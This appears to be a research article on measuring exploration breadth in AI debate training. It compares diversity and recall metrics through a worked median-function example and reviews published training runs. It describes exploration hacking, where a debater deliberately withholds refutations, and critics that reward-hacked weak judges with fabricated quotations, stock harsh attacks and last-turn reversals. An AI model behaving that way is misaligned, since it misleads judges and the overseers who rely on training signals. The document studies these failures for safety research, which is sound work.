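# Measuring how widely debate training has searched for refutations

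## What debate training has to find, and what exploring means

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, OpenAI, 2018) proposed debate as a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training makes the winner's behaviour more likely. The hope is that honest answers win, because a false answer has a flaw somewhere and the opposing model has an incentive to point it out.

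That hope depends on the critic finding flaws in false answers. Training doesn't penalize a false answer for a flaw that no critic names, so anyone who wants to rely on debate training needs some idea of how widely the critic has searched.

### The game and the training

The 2018 version is a zero-sum game in which two models see a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which side gave the most true and useful information.

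Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, but Irving and colleagues argue that this path is evidence about the whole tree if two strong players chose it.

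Several recent experiments use an asymmetric version of debate in which one model, the proposer, gives an answer and another, the critic, attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single Google DeepMind model to play both roles on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model with fixed weights, which voted eight separate times on each exchange. The proposer's reward was its share of the votes, $r$, and the critic's was $1 - r$, so if the proposer won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

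Reinforcement learning turns these rewards into changes in the model by comparing attempts with one another. In the runs that *Research update rl on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes, the models played eight debates on each question, and the algorithm subtracted the average critic reward from the reward of each critic:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j$$

Critiques with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The critic therefore learns which of its own attempts did better than the others, but nothing directly about critiques it did not write. The proposer's attempts are compared in the same way, in a separate group.

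### Where the honesty argument needs a search

The case for honesty runs roughly like this:

1. The proposer gives a false answer.
2. Because the answer is false, it or its defence contains a flaw that a critic could expose.
3. The critic finds the flaw and states it.
4. The judge recognises the flaw as real and decides for the critic.
5. False answers therefore earn less than true ones, and training moves the proposer towards the truth.

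Irving and colleagues rest the argument on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. But even where a refutation exists and is easy to state, someone still has to find it. The search assumption, in the third line, is that someone will find it.

Optimal play makes the search free. Let $H(q, x, y)$ be the judge's verdict on question $q$, answer $x$ and reply $y$, with 1 meaning that the answer stands. Against a perfect critic, the proposer wins with $x$ only if

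$$\forall y.\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

The quantifier covers every possible reply, including a clever objection nobody would think of. With more rounds, the quantifiers alternate. Irving and colleagues show that optimal play before a judge with modest computing power can then solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. They offer this as an analogy and do not expect practical learning algorithms to achieve it.

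Training tests an answer only against the replies that the critic happened to sample, rather than every possible reply. In the ideal game, the proposer looks for the answer $a$ that survives the strongest critique $c$, which means maximising $\min_c J(a, c)$, where $J$ is the judge's belief that the proposer is right. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) sampled 50 critiques for each answer and used their effect on the judge instead, because the researchers could not compute that minimum. The minimum over a sample can never be lower than the minimum over all critiques, so any error favours the proposer and makes a false answer look stronger than it is.

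If each critique has probability $p$ of containing the winning refutation, the chance that $n$ independent critiques all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, a critic that makes eight attempts finds the refutation less than 1% of the time, and it would need about 690 attempts at the same answer for an even chance.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics has already met this obstacle. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the group average, so several standard algorithms learn nothing from the problem. Such failures are common. In *POPE* (2026), a small model given 32 attempts at each problem solved fewer than half the problems in one widely used set. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried several remedies on a graph-search task, including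 incentives for diverse outputs. None worked if the starting model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set did work, with no change to the algorithm.

That last result gives reasons for both concern and optimism. A critic that never samples a refutation gets no reward for it, and a bonus for variety may not help. But skills the critic learns on easy flaws can raise $p$ on hard ones, so it may later find refutations it could not find early in training.

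Unlike right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, debate rewards can keep changing the critic even when every attempt fails. If all eight critiques miss the real flaw, the judge's votes will usually still differ a little between them. Training then makes the critic more likely to raise whichever mistaken or trivial objection the judge rated highest.

Players may also lose the ability to find a flaw they found earlier in training. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both players become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer practice it, and then lose to a player that starts lying again.

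Theorists have worked on making refutations easier to find. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the original framework assumed an honest player able to simulate an exponential number of steps, and they design protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. The alignment team at UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a further obstacle called the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw would take an honest player exponentially long to locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that for any strategy of the first player, the second has a counter-strategy of bounded size. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), that counter-strategy may depend on the opponent's in a complicated way, and its own protocol instead lets the critic efficiently identify a flawed sub-claim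 whenever a claim is wrong. These results are real progress on how hard the search has to be, but it still has to be measured whether a particular critic carries out the search after a particular training run.

### What an exploration guarantee asks for

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), also at UK AISI, tried to list everything a developer would have to show before relying on debate. The paper outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) reduces the debate part to two requirements. The game must make honesty the winning policy at equilibrium, and there must be evidence that training reached that equilibrium.

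Equilibrium here means that neither player could do noticeably better with any other policy. A reward curve that has levelled off suggests that small changes no longer help, but it does not establish equilibrium. A critic that keeps trying the same three objections produces the same flat curve as one that has run out of flaws to find.

To close the gap, Buhl and colleagues ask for "exploration guarantees", which they define as evidence that the models are not missing out on high reward from strategies they have not explored. Their main worry is exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* explains that a debater might be able to find the counterargument that exposes a flaw but avoid doing so, which leaves the judge with the wrong conclusion. Buhl and colleagues say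 that treating this as the main danger is "mostly a hunch", and they also list the possibility that training gets stuck. The two look the same in the transcripts because the refutation is missing either way.

For critics, the guarantee amounts to a bound on a shortfall. If $V(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a critic with policy $\pi$ against the current proposer, then

$$\text{shortfall}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi') - V(\pi)$$

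where the maximum runs over all policies that a critic of this size could have. Nobody can compute that maximum directly, so the sketch lists indirect routes. Developers could draw many samples from a trusted model, keep the best, and use the improvement as a lower bound on how much exploring the model in training ought to manage. They could train another model to predict the returns to further exploration. Or they could freeze the proposer and go on training the critic: if the proposer's reward hardly drops, there was probably little left to find. This last check looks like the most practical of the three, though it starts from the same critic with the same habits, and further training could miss whatever the earlier training missed. Buhl and colleagues do not think any of their ideas yet gives a robust guarantee, and they call this a "major gap" in the sketch.

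The formula does not include variety of output. A critic can produce a hundred different complaints about notation, miss the fatal error, and still have a large shortfall. Forcing variety can also damage the model. The experiments in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) included a bonus for entropy, the standard measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. A large bonus made the text incoherent and did not get the model to abandon its bad strategy.

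A critic can also have little variety and no shortfall. Exposing one flaw is enough to win a debate, so a critic that goes straight to the fatal flaw every time has nothing more to find. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains a general version of this point: once a policy's expected reward exceeds that of random choice, the maximum entropy it can have falls as its expected reward rises, so some loss of variety comes with success.

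The number of attempts is also a poor measure of how widely a search has explored. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models searching for the highest point of a hidden function did worse than simple explore-then-exploit programs. The models often settled early on a local peak and spent most of their remaining tries close to it.

### The space of refutations, and its missing total

To measure how much a critic has explored, we first have to define what there is to explore. For example, a proposer might claim that there are 26 primes below 100 and supply a list. The true number is 25, and the list wrongly includes 91.

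The outermost layer of the space consists of all the texts a critic could write, about $10^{400}$ of them with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a limit of 100 words. Nearly all are gibberish, and many of the rest make the same point in different words. For example, "91 is divisible by 7" and "seven thirteens are 91" are the same refutation. So the useful unit is a group of texts that identify the same flaw, and exploration breadth is the number of these groups that the critic has tried. A text has to be correct to count as a refutation, so "You left out 51" doesn't count, because 51 is 3 times 17.

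A refutation is decision-relevant if it would change the verdict of a judge who understood and checked it. Suppose the proposer's list had included 91 but left out 2. The total would be 25, which is correct. "91 is not prime" would still correctly refute a step, but it should not change the verdict of a judge who rules on the final number, as the judge did in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues. Relevance also depends on the possible replies. For example, the passport objection rules out Bali only if no expedited service exists.

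Anyone can check a full list of the primes below 100 and count its flaws, but people want debate for questions where such a check is impractical. Buhl and colleagues describe an ideal procedure in which every possible argument and counterargument is written out at every stage and a judge rules on every path. They expect this would give correct answers, but it would take far too much work to run, and debate is supposed to be the shortcut. Counting every decisive refutation of an answer would take something close to that full expansion, and anyone able to carry it out would hardly need debate.

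Evaluators can count the flaws a critic has found, but they usually don't know how many there are in total, so they can't tell what fraction it has found. A critic that has found five distinct decisive flaws may have found five out of five or five out of fifty. Extrapolating from those flaws is risky, since the ones it missed are probably harder to find. Even counting the flaws it found requires a judgment, because two careful readers can disagree on whether a sign error and the wrong formula it leads to are one flaw or two. Evaluators can plant errors in an answer to get a known total, but that total covers only the planted errors.

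### True refutations and persuasive false ones

Critics are rewarded for persuading the judge, who can reject a true refutation or accept a false one. During training, critics have won judges over with fabricated quotations and with harsh, empty complaints. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate improved verdicts only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

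This limits what an exploration guarantee can provide. A critic with no shortfall has found the best way to win before this judge, but that might be a bluff. Buhl and colleagues note that more exploration does not necessarily lead to better outcomes if the reward is bad. A record of won debates therefore cannot serve as a record of refutations unless someone checks, separately from the judge's vote, that each winning critique identifies a real flaw.

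### Three tests for a measure

There are four obvious ways to track a critic's search. Self-BLEU is the overlap of word sequences between texts, so a low score means varied wording. Embedding spread is the distance between texts after a model has turned each into a vector. Cluster coverage is the number or share of distinct groups of arguments that the sampled texts reach. Planted-flaw recall is the share of deliberately inserted errors that the critic identifies. Each measure can improve for reasons unrelated to discovery, and three tests help to catch this.

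The new-flaw test checks whether the exploration measure rises when the critic finds a decisive flaw it had not found before. An evaluator adds one such critique to an existing set and recomputes the measure, then does the same with a new but irrelevant complaint. If both raise the measure equally, it tracks topic rather than decisive flaws.

The paraphrase test rewords the critiques without changing which flaws they identify. The measure should stay the same. A measure that never changed would also pass, so this test means little without the new-flaw test.

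The reward test is harder to run and probably matters most. It checks whether the measure remains informative once training rewards the critic for improving it. A measure can track discovery well in critiques that weren't optimised for it, then stop doing so once it becomes a target. This happened with the judge's verdict when Arcadia Alignment selected coding solutions more and more strongly for the judge's approval, with no critic involved. The proposer's win rate rose while the accuracy of its solutions fell. Similarly, a reward for reaching new clusters could produce critiques that are new but irrelevant, and a reward for catching planted flaws could produce a critic that has learned the habits of whoever planted them. Checking for this requires training on the measure and then counting real decisive flaws by some other means.

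## A worked example: three critics, one false answer, four measures

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of any list of numbers, or `None` if the list is empty. The proposer submits this Python code and claims that it works:

```python
def median(l):
  k = len(l) // 2
  return l[k]
```

The code returns the element halfway along the list, and it has three decisive flaws. It never sorts, so for the list 3, 1, 2 it returns 1 when the median is 2. It mishandles lists of even length, returning 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4 when the median is 2.5. It also crashes on an empty list. The code has other blemishes that don't affect its output, such as the lack of a docstring (the short description at the top of a function).

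Three critics each write six critiques of the same false answer, which has three decisive flaws. Critic A finds one of these flaws and words it six ways. Critic B makes six trivial complaints. Critic C names all three flaws, twice each, always with the same sentence pattern. The example, including the two-dimensional vectors that stand in for embeddings, was constructed to make the measures disagree, so it isn't evidence of how often real critics behave like this.

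| Critic | Critique | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | The code never sorts its input. | (1, 0) |
| A | Nobody put the numbers in order first. | (1, 0) |
| A | Sorting is missing. | (1, 0) |
| A | A shuffled list gives the wrong middle value. | (0.96, 0.28) |
| A | Given 3, 1, 2 it returns 1 instead of 2. | (0.96, 0.28) |
| A | Position in an unsorted list has nothing to do with rank. | (0.96, 0.28) |
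| B | The function has no usage example. | (0, 1) |
| B | The function has no type hints. | (−0.28, 0.96) |
| B | The name l looks like the digit 1. | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| B | The variable k is unnecessary. | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| B | Indentation should be four spaces. | (−0.96, 0.28) |
| B | Someone should write a docstring. | (−1, 0) |
| C (twice) | This function fails because it never sorts the input list. | (1, 0) |
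| C (twice) | This function fails because it mishandles lists of even length. | (0.8, 0.6) |
| C (twice) | This function fails because it crashes on an empty list. | (0.6, 0.8) |

### Self-BLEU

BLEU began as a score for machine translation. It measures how many of the word sequences in a text also occur in one or more reference texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, applied it to a set of generated texts by scoring each one against all the others:

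$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{BLEU}\big(x_i, \{x_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

Full BLEU, as *AutoMetrics* (2025) describes it, combines the scores for sequences of different lengths with a geometric mean and penalises texts that are too short. For hand calculation it is enough to use two-word sequences and leave out the rest. If $G_i$ is the set of two-word sequences in critique $i$, then

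$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\big|\,G_i \cap \bigcup_{j \neq i} G_j\,\big|}{|G_i|}$$

Critic A never uses the same two-word sequence in two critiques, so its overlap is 0.00. Two of Critic B's complaints begin "The function has no", which gives each of them three shared sequences out of five. The other four share nothing, so the average is $(0.6 + 0.6)/6 = 0.20$. Critic C found everything, but it writes every sentence twice, so every sequence recurs and its overlap is 1.00, the score for the least varied output possible.

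A self-BLEU score depends on how the texts are compared and on the length of the word sequences. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) averages over pairs of texts instead of comparing each text with all the rest at once. Critic C scores 0.56 by this method, because each of its critiques is identical to one other and shares only the opening words with four more. In the results of Zhu and colleagues, one model scored 0.92 on two-word sequences and 0.41 on five-word sequences. Their results also show that sequence length can change how models rank, since LeakGAN was more repetitive than TextGAN on two-word sequences but less repetitive on three-word sequences.

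### Embedding spread and the Vendi score

Texts that an embedding model treats as similar get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual distance between two vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, give the average over all pairs as

$$\text{spread} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}, \qquad d_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)$$

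They call this the most commonly used embedding measure and, after testing it against 20 others, advise against using it.

All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Six critiques make 15 pairs. For Critic A, nine pairs are 0.04 apart and the rest are at distance 0, so the spread is $0.36/15 = 0.02$. For Critic C, three pairs are at distance 0 and the other twelve are split equally among distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.04, so the spread is $2.56/15 = 0.17$. The same calculation for Critic B gives 0.32, the widest spread of the three. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, warn that irrelevant content can raise semantic diversity, and Critic B is an extreme case of this.

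This example assumes an embedding that follows subject matter, but an evaluator could pick one that responds to style instead. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the same topics. With a meaning embedding, the two sets had almost the same spread, 0.825 and 0.824. With a style embedding, the human essays had a spread of 0.348 and the models' essays 0.089. Critic A would probably overtake Critic C if the evaluator used a style embedding.

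Average distance also flattens as the number of kinds grows. If a critic draws equally from $k$ completely dissimilar kinds of objection, two random critiques are of different kinds with probability $1 - 1/k$. Going from 10 kinds to 20 therefore moves the expected distance only from 0.90 to 0.95. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles in this case. It starts from a table $K$ of similarities between every pair of texts, in which each text has similarity 1 with itself. If $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, then

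$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The result is an effective number of distinct items. It equals 1 if all the texts are identical and $n$ if they are all completely dissimilar.

The evaluator chooses how to measure similarity. If two critiques have similarity 1 when they make the same complaint and 0 otherwise, Critic A scores 1, Critic B scores 6 and Critic C scores 3. (Cosine similarity on the stipulated vectors would be a poor choice, because two-dimensional vectors give at most two nonzero eigenvalues and so a score of at most 2.) The score also falls when a critic spends its attempts unevenly. If Critic C named the sorting flaw four times and the other two once each, its score would drop from 3 to 2.4, though it would have found the same three flaws. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality, and a critic's search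 needs one because six different trivial complaints score the same as six different fatal ones.

### Cluster coverage and planted-flaw recall

The measures so far need only the critic's own texts. Coverage and recall also need a list of what there was to find.

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, wanted to know how much of the range of human comments on a video language models could reproduce. They sorted the comments on each video into clusters by meaning and counted a cluster as covered if at least one generated comment fell into it. With weight $w_k$ for cluster $k$,

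$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[\text{at least one text falls in cluster } k]}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The median function's three decisive flaws and six blemishes make nine clusters. With equal weights, Critic A covers one of the nine (0.11), Critic B six (0.67) and Critic C three (0.33).

Tripto and colleagues had human comments to define the clusters. Someone evaluating a critic may have only the critiques, and then the clusters leave out any flaw that no critic found. If only Critics A and B had attacked the function, their twelve critiques would form seven clusters. Their combined coverage would be 100%, even though they had missed two of the three decisive flaws.

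Planted-flaw recall avoids this problem for the flaws that the evaluator put there. If $P$ is the set of planted flaws and $F$ the set of flaws that at least one critique correctly identifies, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap P|}{|P|}$$

If an evaluator had planted the three decisive flaws, recall would be 1/3 for Critic A, 0 for Critic B and 1 for Critic C. Recall is close to coverage with a weight of zero on every blemish, except that a critique must be correct to count toward recall, whereas a text can be assigned to a cluster just for being about the right subject.

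It can be hard to decide whether a critique is right. Arcadia Alignment published two critiques of a faulty solution to a coding problem about how long a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. The solution was a guessed formula, and both critiques tested it on the same small cases. For a tree with two branches of length one, the formula gives 6. The weaker critique also calculated 6, called the match accidental, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. The stronger critique calculated 4 and claimed a counterexample, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The true value is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The stronger critique therefore chose an input for which the formula does fail, but miscalculated the correct value. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether that counts as correct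 identification. The two critiques are also very similar in wording and topic, so text measures would barely distinguish them.

### How the rankings conflict

| Measure | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word overlap (lower is more varied) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | A, B, C |
| Embedding spread | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.17 | B, C, A |
| Vendi score, by complaint | 1 | 6 | 3 | B, C, A |
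| Cluster coverage, nine clusters | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.33 | B, C, A |
| Planted-flaw recall | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 | C, A, B |

Every critic comes first on something. Spread, Vendi and coverage all rank the critic with no refutations highest, so their agreement here is not corroboration.

The cause is easier to see in the new-flaw test, which gives Critic A a seventh critique, either Critic C's about the empty list or Critic B's about the docstring. The empty-list critique, which identifies a new decisive flaw, raises the spread from 0.02 to 0.10, while the docstring critique raises it to 0.58. Either critique raises coverage from one cluster to two and the Vendi score from 1 to 1.5, and leaves the overlap at zero. Only recall separates the two, because it rises from 1/3 to 2/3 with the empty-list critique and stays at 1/3 with the docstring critique. The sizes of the increases in spread depend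 on the stipulated vectors, but only the recall formula accounts for whether a critique is decisive.

Two-word overlap also fails the paraphrase test. If Critic C reworded its three repeat critiques without reusing any two-word sequence, its overlap would drop from 1.00 to 0.22 even though it still named the same flaws.

### Sample size

Critic C's overlap is 1.00 partly because it has six critiques. The first three share only their opening words, four sequences out of nine, so their overlap is 0.44. The more texts there are, the more likely a given sequence is to appear in another one. Self-BLEU scores are therefore hard to compare across papers unless the papers state the number of texts. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that the paper that introduced self-BLEU is unclear about this number. The 2019 paper itself uses 1,000 sentences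 and scores each against the other 999.

Coverage and recall can only rise with more attempts. If the critic hits cluster $k$ with probability $p_k$ on each independent attempt, the expected share of $K$ equally weighted clusters that it reaches in $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[1 - (1-p_k)^n\big]$$

The term $(1-p_k)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ attempts miss flaw $k$. A critic that picks one of the three decisive flaws at random each time has an expected recall of 33% after one attempt, 70% after three and 91% after six. Comparing this critic after six attempts with another critic after three would mostly measure the difference in the number of attempts.

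Mean distance handles changes in sample size better. Tripto and colleagues note that the average over pairs is an unbiased estimate of the expected dissimilarity of two independent draws, so a larger sample makes it more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Critic C's draws aren't independent, because it works through its three flaws in turn, and its mean distance falls from 0.21 for the first three critiques to 0.17 for all six. The Utrecht benchmark, which advised against mean distance, notes that measures defined as sums over texts grow with the sample. Graph entropy, which it recommends as the best single measure, is one of them. The benchmark avoided the problem by using 10,000 texts in every set. The Vendi score can't exceed the number of texts, so it can count at most six kinds of objection in six critiques.

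### Cluster granularity

Nine clusters seemed natural for the median function, but other groupings are easy to defend. An evaluator could treat every distinct sentence as its own cluster, group all the blemishes as "style", or separate only correctness from style.

| Grouping | Clusters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every distinct sentence | 15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Every distinct complaint | 9 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
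| Each decisive flaw, plus one cluster for style | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Correctness and style | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The four measures place Critic C last, second, first and level with the others, in that order, on the same eighteen critiques. The four-cluster version gives the most useful answer, but only because whoever chose the clusters already knew which complaints were decisive. When nobody knows that, the choice of grouping can determine the result.

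Real data show similar discrepancies. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of websites made with AI coding tools, reports that 73 designs are equivalent to 12.0 distinct ones by a variant of the Vendi score. Sorting the same designs into six archetypes, and counting each leftover design separately, gives 6.0 or 8.0 depending on the index.

A language model can do the grouping instead. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) has a model judge whether two texts are similar, using a criterion that the researchers write for each task. Texts linked by a chain of matches go into the same cluster. For critiques, the criterion could be "identifies the same flaw", which is much closer to what debate training needs than distance between vectors. However, chaining can merge distinct flaws. If a critic adds the vague complaint "it picks the wrong element", the model might reasonably match it to both the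 sorting flaw and the even-length flaw. Those two flaws would then merge into one cluster, and Critic C's count would fall even though the complaint identified nothing new.

### Pooling across questions

Debate training covers thousands of questions, so variety can be measured within each question or across all of them. Guo and colleagues distinguish per-input diversity, the variety of outputs for a single input, from across-input diversity, which takes one output for each of many inputs. Suppose a critic attacks sixty different functions, making a different objection to each but repeating that objection whenever it tries the same function again. Its Vendi score by complaint is 60 across questions but 1 on any single question. Exploration breadth concerns the per-question score, because a false answer survives if the critic misses its flaw, even if the critic's objections to other answers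 were varied.

Pooling can also hide a complete failure on some of the questions. For example, a critic might write six critiques for each of 100 questions, searching normally on 86 of them but writing the same empty sentence every time on the other 14, perhaps all of one type. In this example, any two critiques are 0.40 apart on average, except that those from the 14 questions are identical to each other.

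The 600 critiques make 179,700 pairs. The blind spot contains 84 critiques, which make 3,486 pairs, or 1.9% of the total. The pooled spread is therefore

$$0.40 \times (1 - 0.019) = 0.392$$

The search has collapsed on 14% of the questions, but the pooled figure has dropped by only 2%, because the collapse affects a pair only if both its members come from the blind spot, and $0.14^2$ is about 0.02. Calculating the spread within each question and then averaging reflects the collapse better, with a drop of 14%, from 0.40 to $0.86 \times 0.40 = 0.344$. But slightly less variety on every question could also produce that drop. Only the separate figures, 86 questions at 0.40 and 14 at zero, distinguish the two cases.

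Average recall has the same weakness. Suppose each of the 100 answers contains one decisive flaw. One critic finds the flaw at every attempt on 86 answers and never on the other 14. A second critic finds it in 86% of its attempts on every answer. Both have an average recall of 0.86 per attempt. With eight independent attempts per answer, the first critic still misses all 14 flaws, while the second misses any given flaw with probability $0.14^8$, about one in seven million.

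A critic's blind spot can change what the proposer learns. Buhl and colleagues suggest that debate training might be sufficient in low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes are acceptable, especially if the bound on errors is tight. Suppose the proposer starts out giving false answers 10% of the time on every type of question. With the first critic, 1.4% of all its answers are false and unchallenged, which may look tolerable. But if false answers in the blind spot sound better to the judge than true ones, training will favour them and the share could climb towards 14%, a risk that an average taken early in training would not reveal.

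Arcadia Alignment's coding experiments provide a small real example. Choosing the strongest of several critiques made no detectable difference to the proposer's average accuracy. It raised accuracy on five of the ten questions, where stronger critiques were better at working out numerical counterexamples. It lowered accuracy on one question, where even the strongest critic failed to find a working counterexample.

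Variety may fall furthest on the questions that matter most. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the distinct answers that models gave during reinforcement learning, both over all questions and over those the model had never solved. Training reduced variety in both groups, but more on the unsolved questions. The paper suggests that a model narrows its answers to questions it has solved, and that this narrowing carries over to the unsolved ones. If critics behave similarly, an average over all questions will overstate how widely they are still searching where they have found no refutation.

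Measuring each question separately gives noisy results. A critic with a 30% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt will miss it six times in a row about 12% of the time, so a zero on one question may be due to chance. Twenty attempts reduce that probability to below 0.1%, but that is more than three times as many attempts. Grouping questions by type requires fewer attempts per question, since 84 straight misses on one type would be hard to attribute to chance, but it works only if the evaluator's types happen to match the blind spot.

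## Debate training runs: what was measured and what critics learned

Each critic in the median example wrote six critiques, but a critic in a real training run writes tens of thousands. By late 2026, several groups had published such runs. The transcripts give some idea of what critics learn when the judge's vote is the only reward. Researchers can learn much less about this from the numbers they usually track.

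### One attack for every proposal

The clearest case is the 2026 research update on debate games in which the models played eight debates on each question. The researchers used problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics problems, and a protocol they call propose-critique-decide. The proposer reasons in private and writes a solution, the critic reasons in private and attacks it, and the judge decides whether the solution is valid. A longer version adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic.

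Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, played both proposer and critic. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model from Meta, in one set of runs and Qwen3-30B itself in another. The researchers also trained two baselines with no critic. In the first, called consultancy, the proposer tried to convince the judge. In the second, an answer key replaced the judge. They expected consultancy to set a floor and the answer-key baseline to set a ceiling.

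The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate ended between the floor and the ceiling, as the researchers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, the four curves were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start. The ranking is tentative because the curves come from a single random seed and the researchers say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

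Other measurements looked much worse. After about 50 training steps of the longer protocol, the Llama judge's verdicts matched the answer key far less often, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to attack every proposal in the same harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete and "not sufficient as a proof" whether or not anything was wrong with it. They call this the spurious-critique strategy. In the longer protocol, the critic also learned to agree with the proposal in its first turn and denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

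The researchers blame two features of the game: the critic gains nothing by being honest, and it speaks last. The high share of correct proposals probably matters too. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B had largely mastered these problems before training, so most proposals had no fatal flaw to find.

To see why this matters, suppose the proposer is right with probability $a$, and a stock attack wins with probability $s$ whatever the answer. A critic that always uses the stock attack earns $s$. Another critic finds the real flaw in every false answer, wins all of those debates, and uses the stock attack only on correct answers. It earns $(1-a) + as$. The extra reward for all that searching is

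$$(1-a) + as - s = (1-a)(1-s)$$

In an invented example where half the answers are false and the stock attack wins 10% of the time, searching is worth 0.45 per debate. That falls to 0.02 if only 10% of the answers are false and the stock attack wins 80% of the time. A better proposer and a more gullible judge can therefore remove nearly all of the critic's incentive to look for flaws.

The proposer kept improving while the judge got worse. This is possible because training compares the proposer's attempts at a problem with one another, so a judge that rejects most of them can still provide a useful training signal if it rejects correct solutions slightly less often than false ones. The researchers similarly suggest that even a proposer that is likely to lose does best by giving the best solution it can.

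### What the four measures would have shown

The researchers didn't compute self-BLEU, embedding spread, cluster coverage or planted-flaw recall. What follows is inference from their description of the critic.

Self-BLEU would probably have risen sharply, because the same stock phrases recur across problems. That rise would have been a useful warning, but it would also have occurred with a critic that named a real flaw every time using a fixed sentence pattern, like Critic C in the median example.

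Embedding spread would probably have fallen among critiques of the same solution. It is harder to predict across different problems, because if critiques mention the problem they attack, the same complaint about a geometry proof and a probability proof could have embeddings that are far apart. A fall would also be hard to interpret, since spread would probably also fall in a run where the critic learned to go straight to the fatal flaw. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes a shrinking range of solutions as the usual result of training a language model on a single reward, and cites earlier work in which embedding spread dropped notably after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

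Cluster coverage would have depended on how the critiques were grouped. It would have fallen sharply if every complaint of incompleteness went into one cluster, but it might have held steady if critiques were grouped by the solution step they point to, because a critic can call any step incomplete.

Planted-flaw recall would have been close to zero if the evaluator required the critique to name the flaw. A hurried evaluator might instead count a flaw as found whenever the judge rejects the answer. Recall would then have risen as the critic got worse, because the judge was rejecting more answers, whether or not they were flawed. This seems like the most dangerous of the possible mistakes, since the evaluator would mistake the result for success.

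The rate at which the judge rejected correct solutions exposed the problem, but it isn't one of the four measures. None of the four penalizes attacks on sound answers. Anyone who measures recall should therefore also give the critic some answers with no planted flaw and count the false alarms. The false-alarm rate shows whether a critic is making up flaws, but not how many kinds of real flaw it has looked for.

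The researchers published full transcripts for 20 randomly chosen problems at six points in training, so readers could check at least some of these inferences on a small sample.

### What win rates and accuracy leave out

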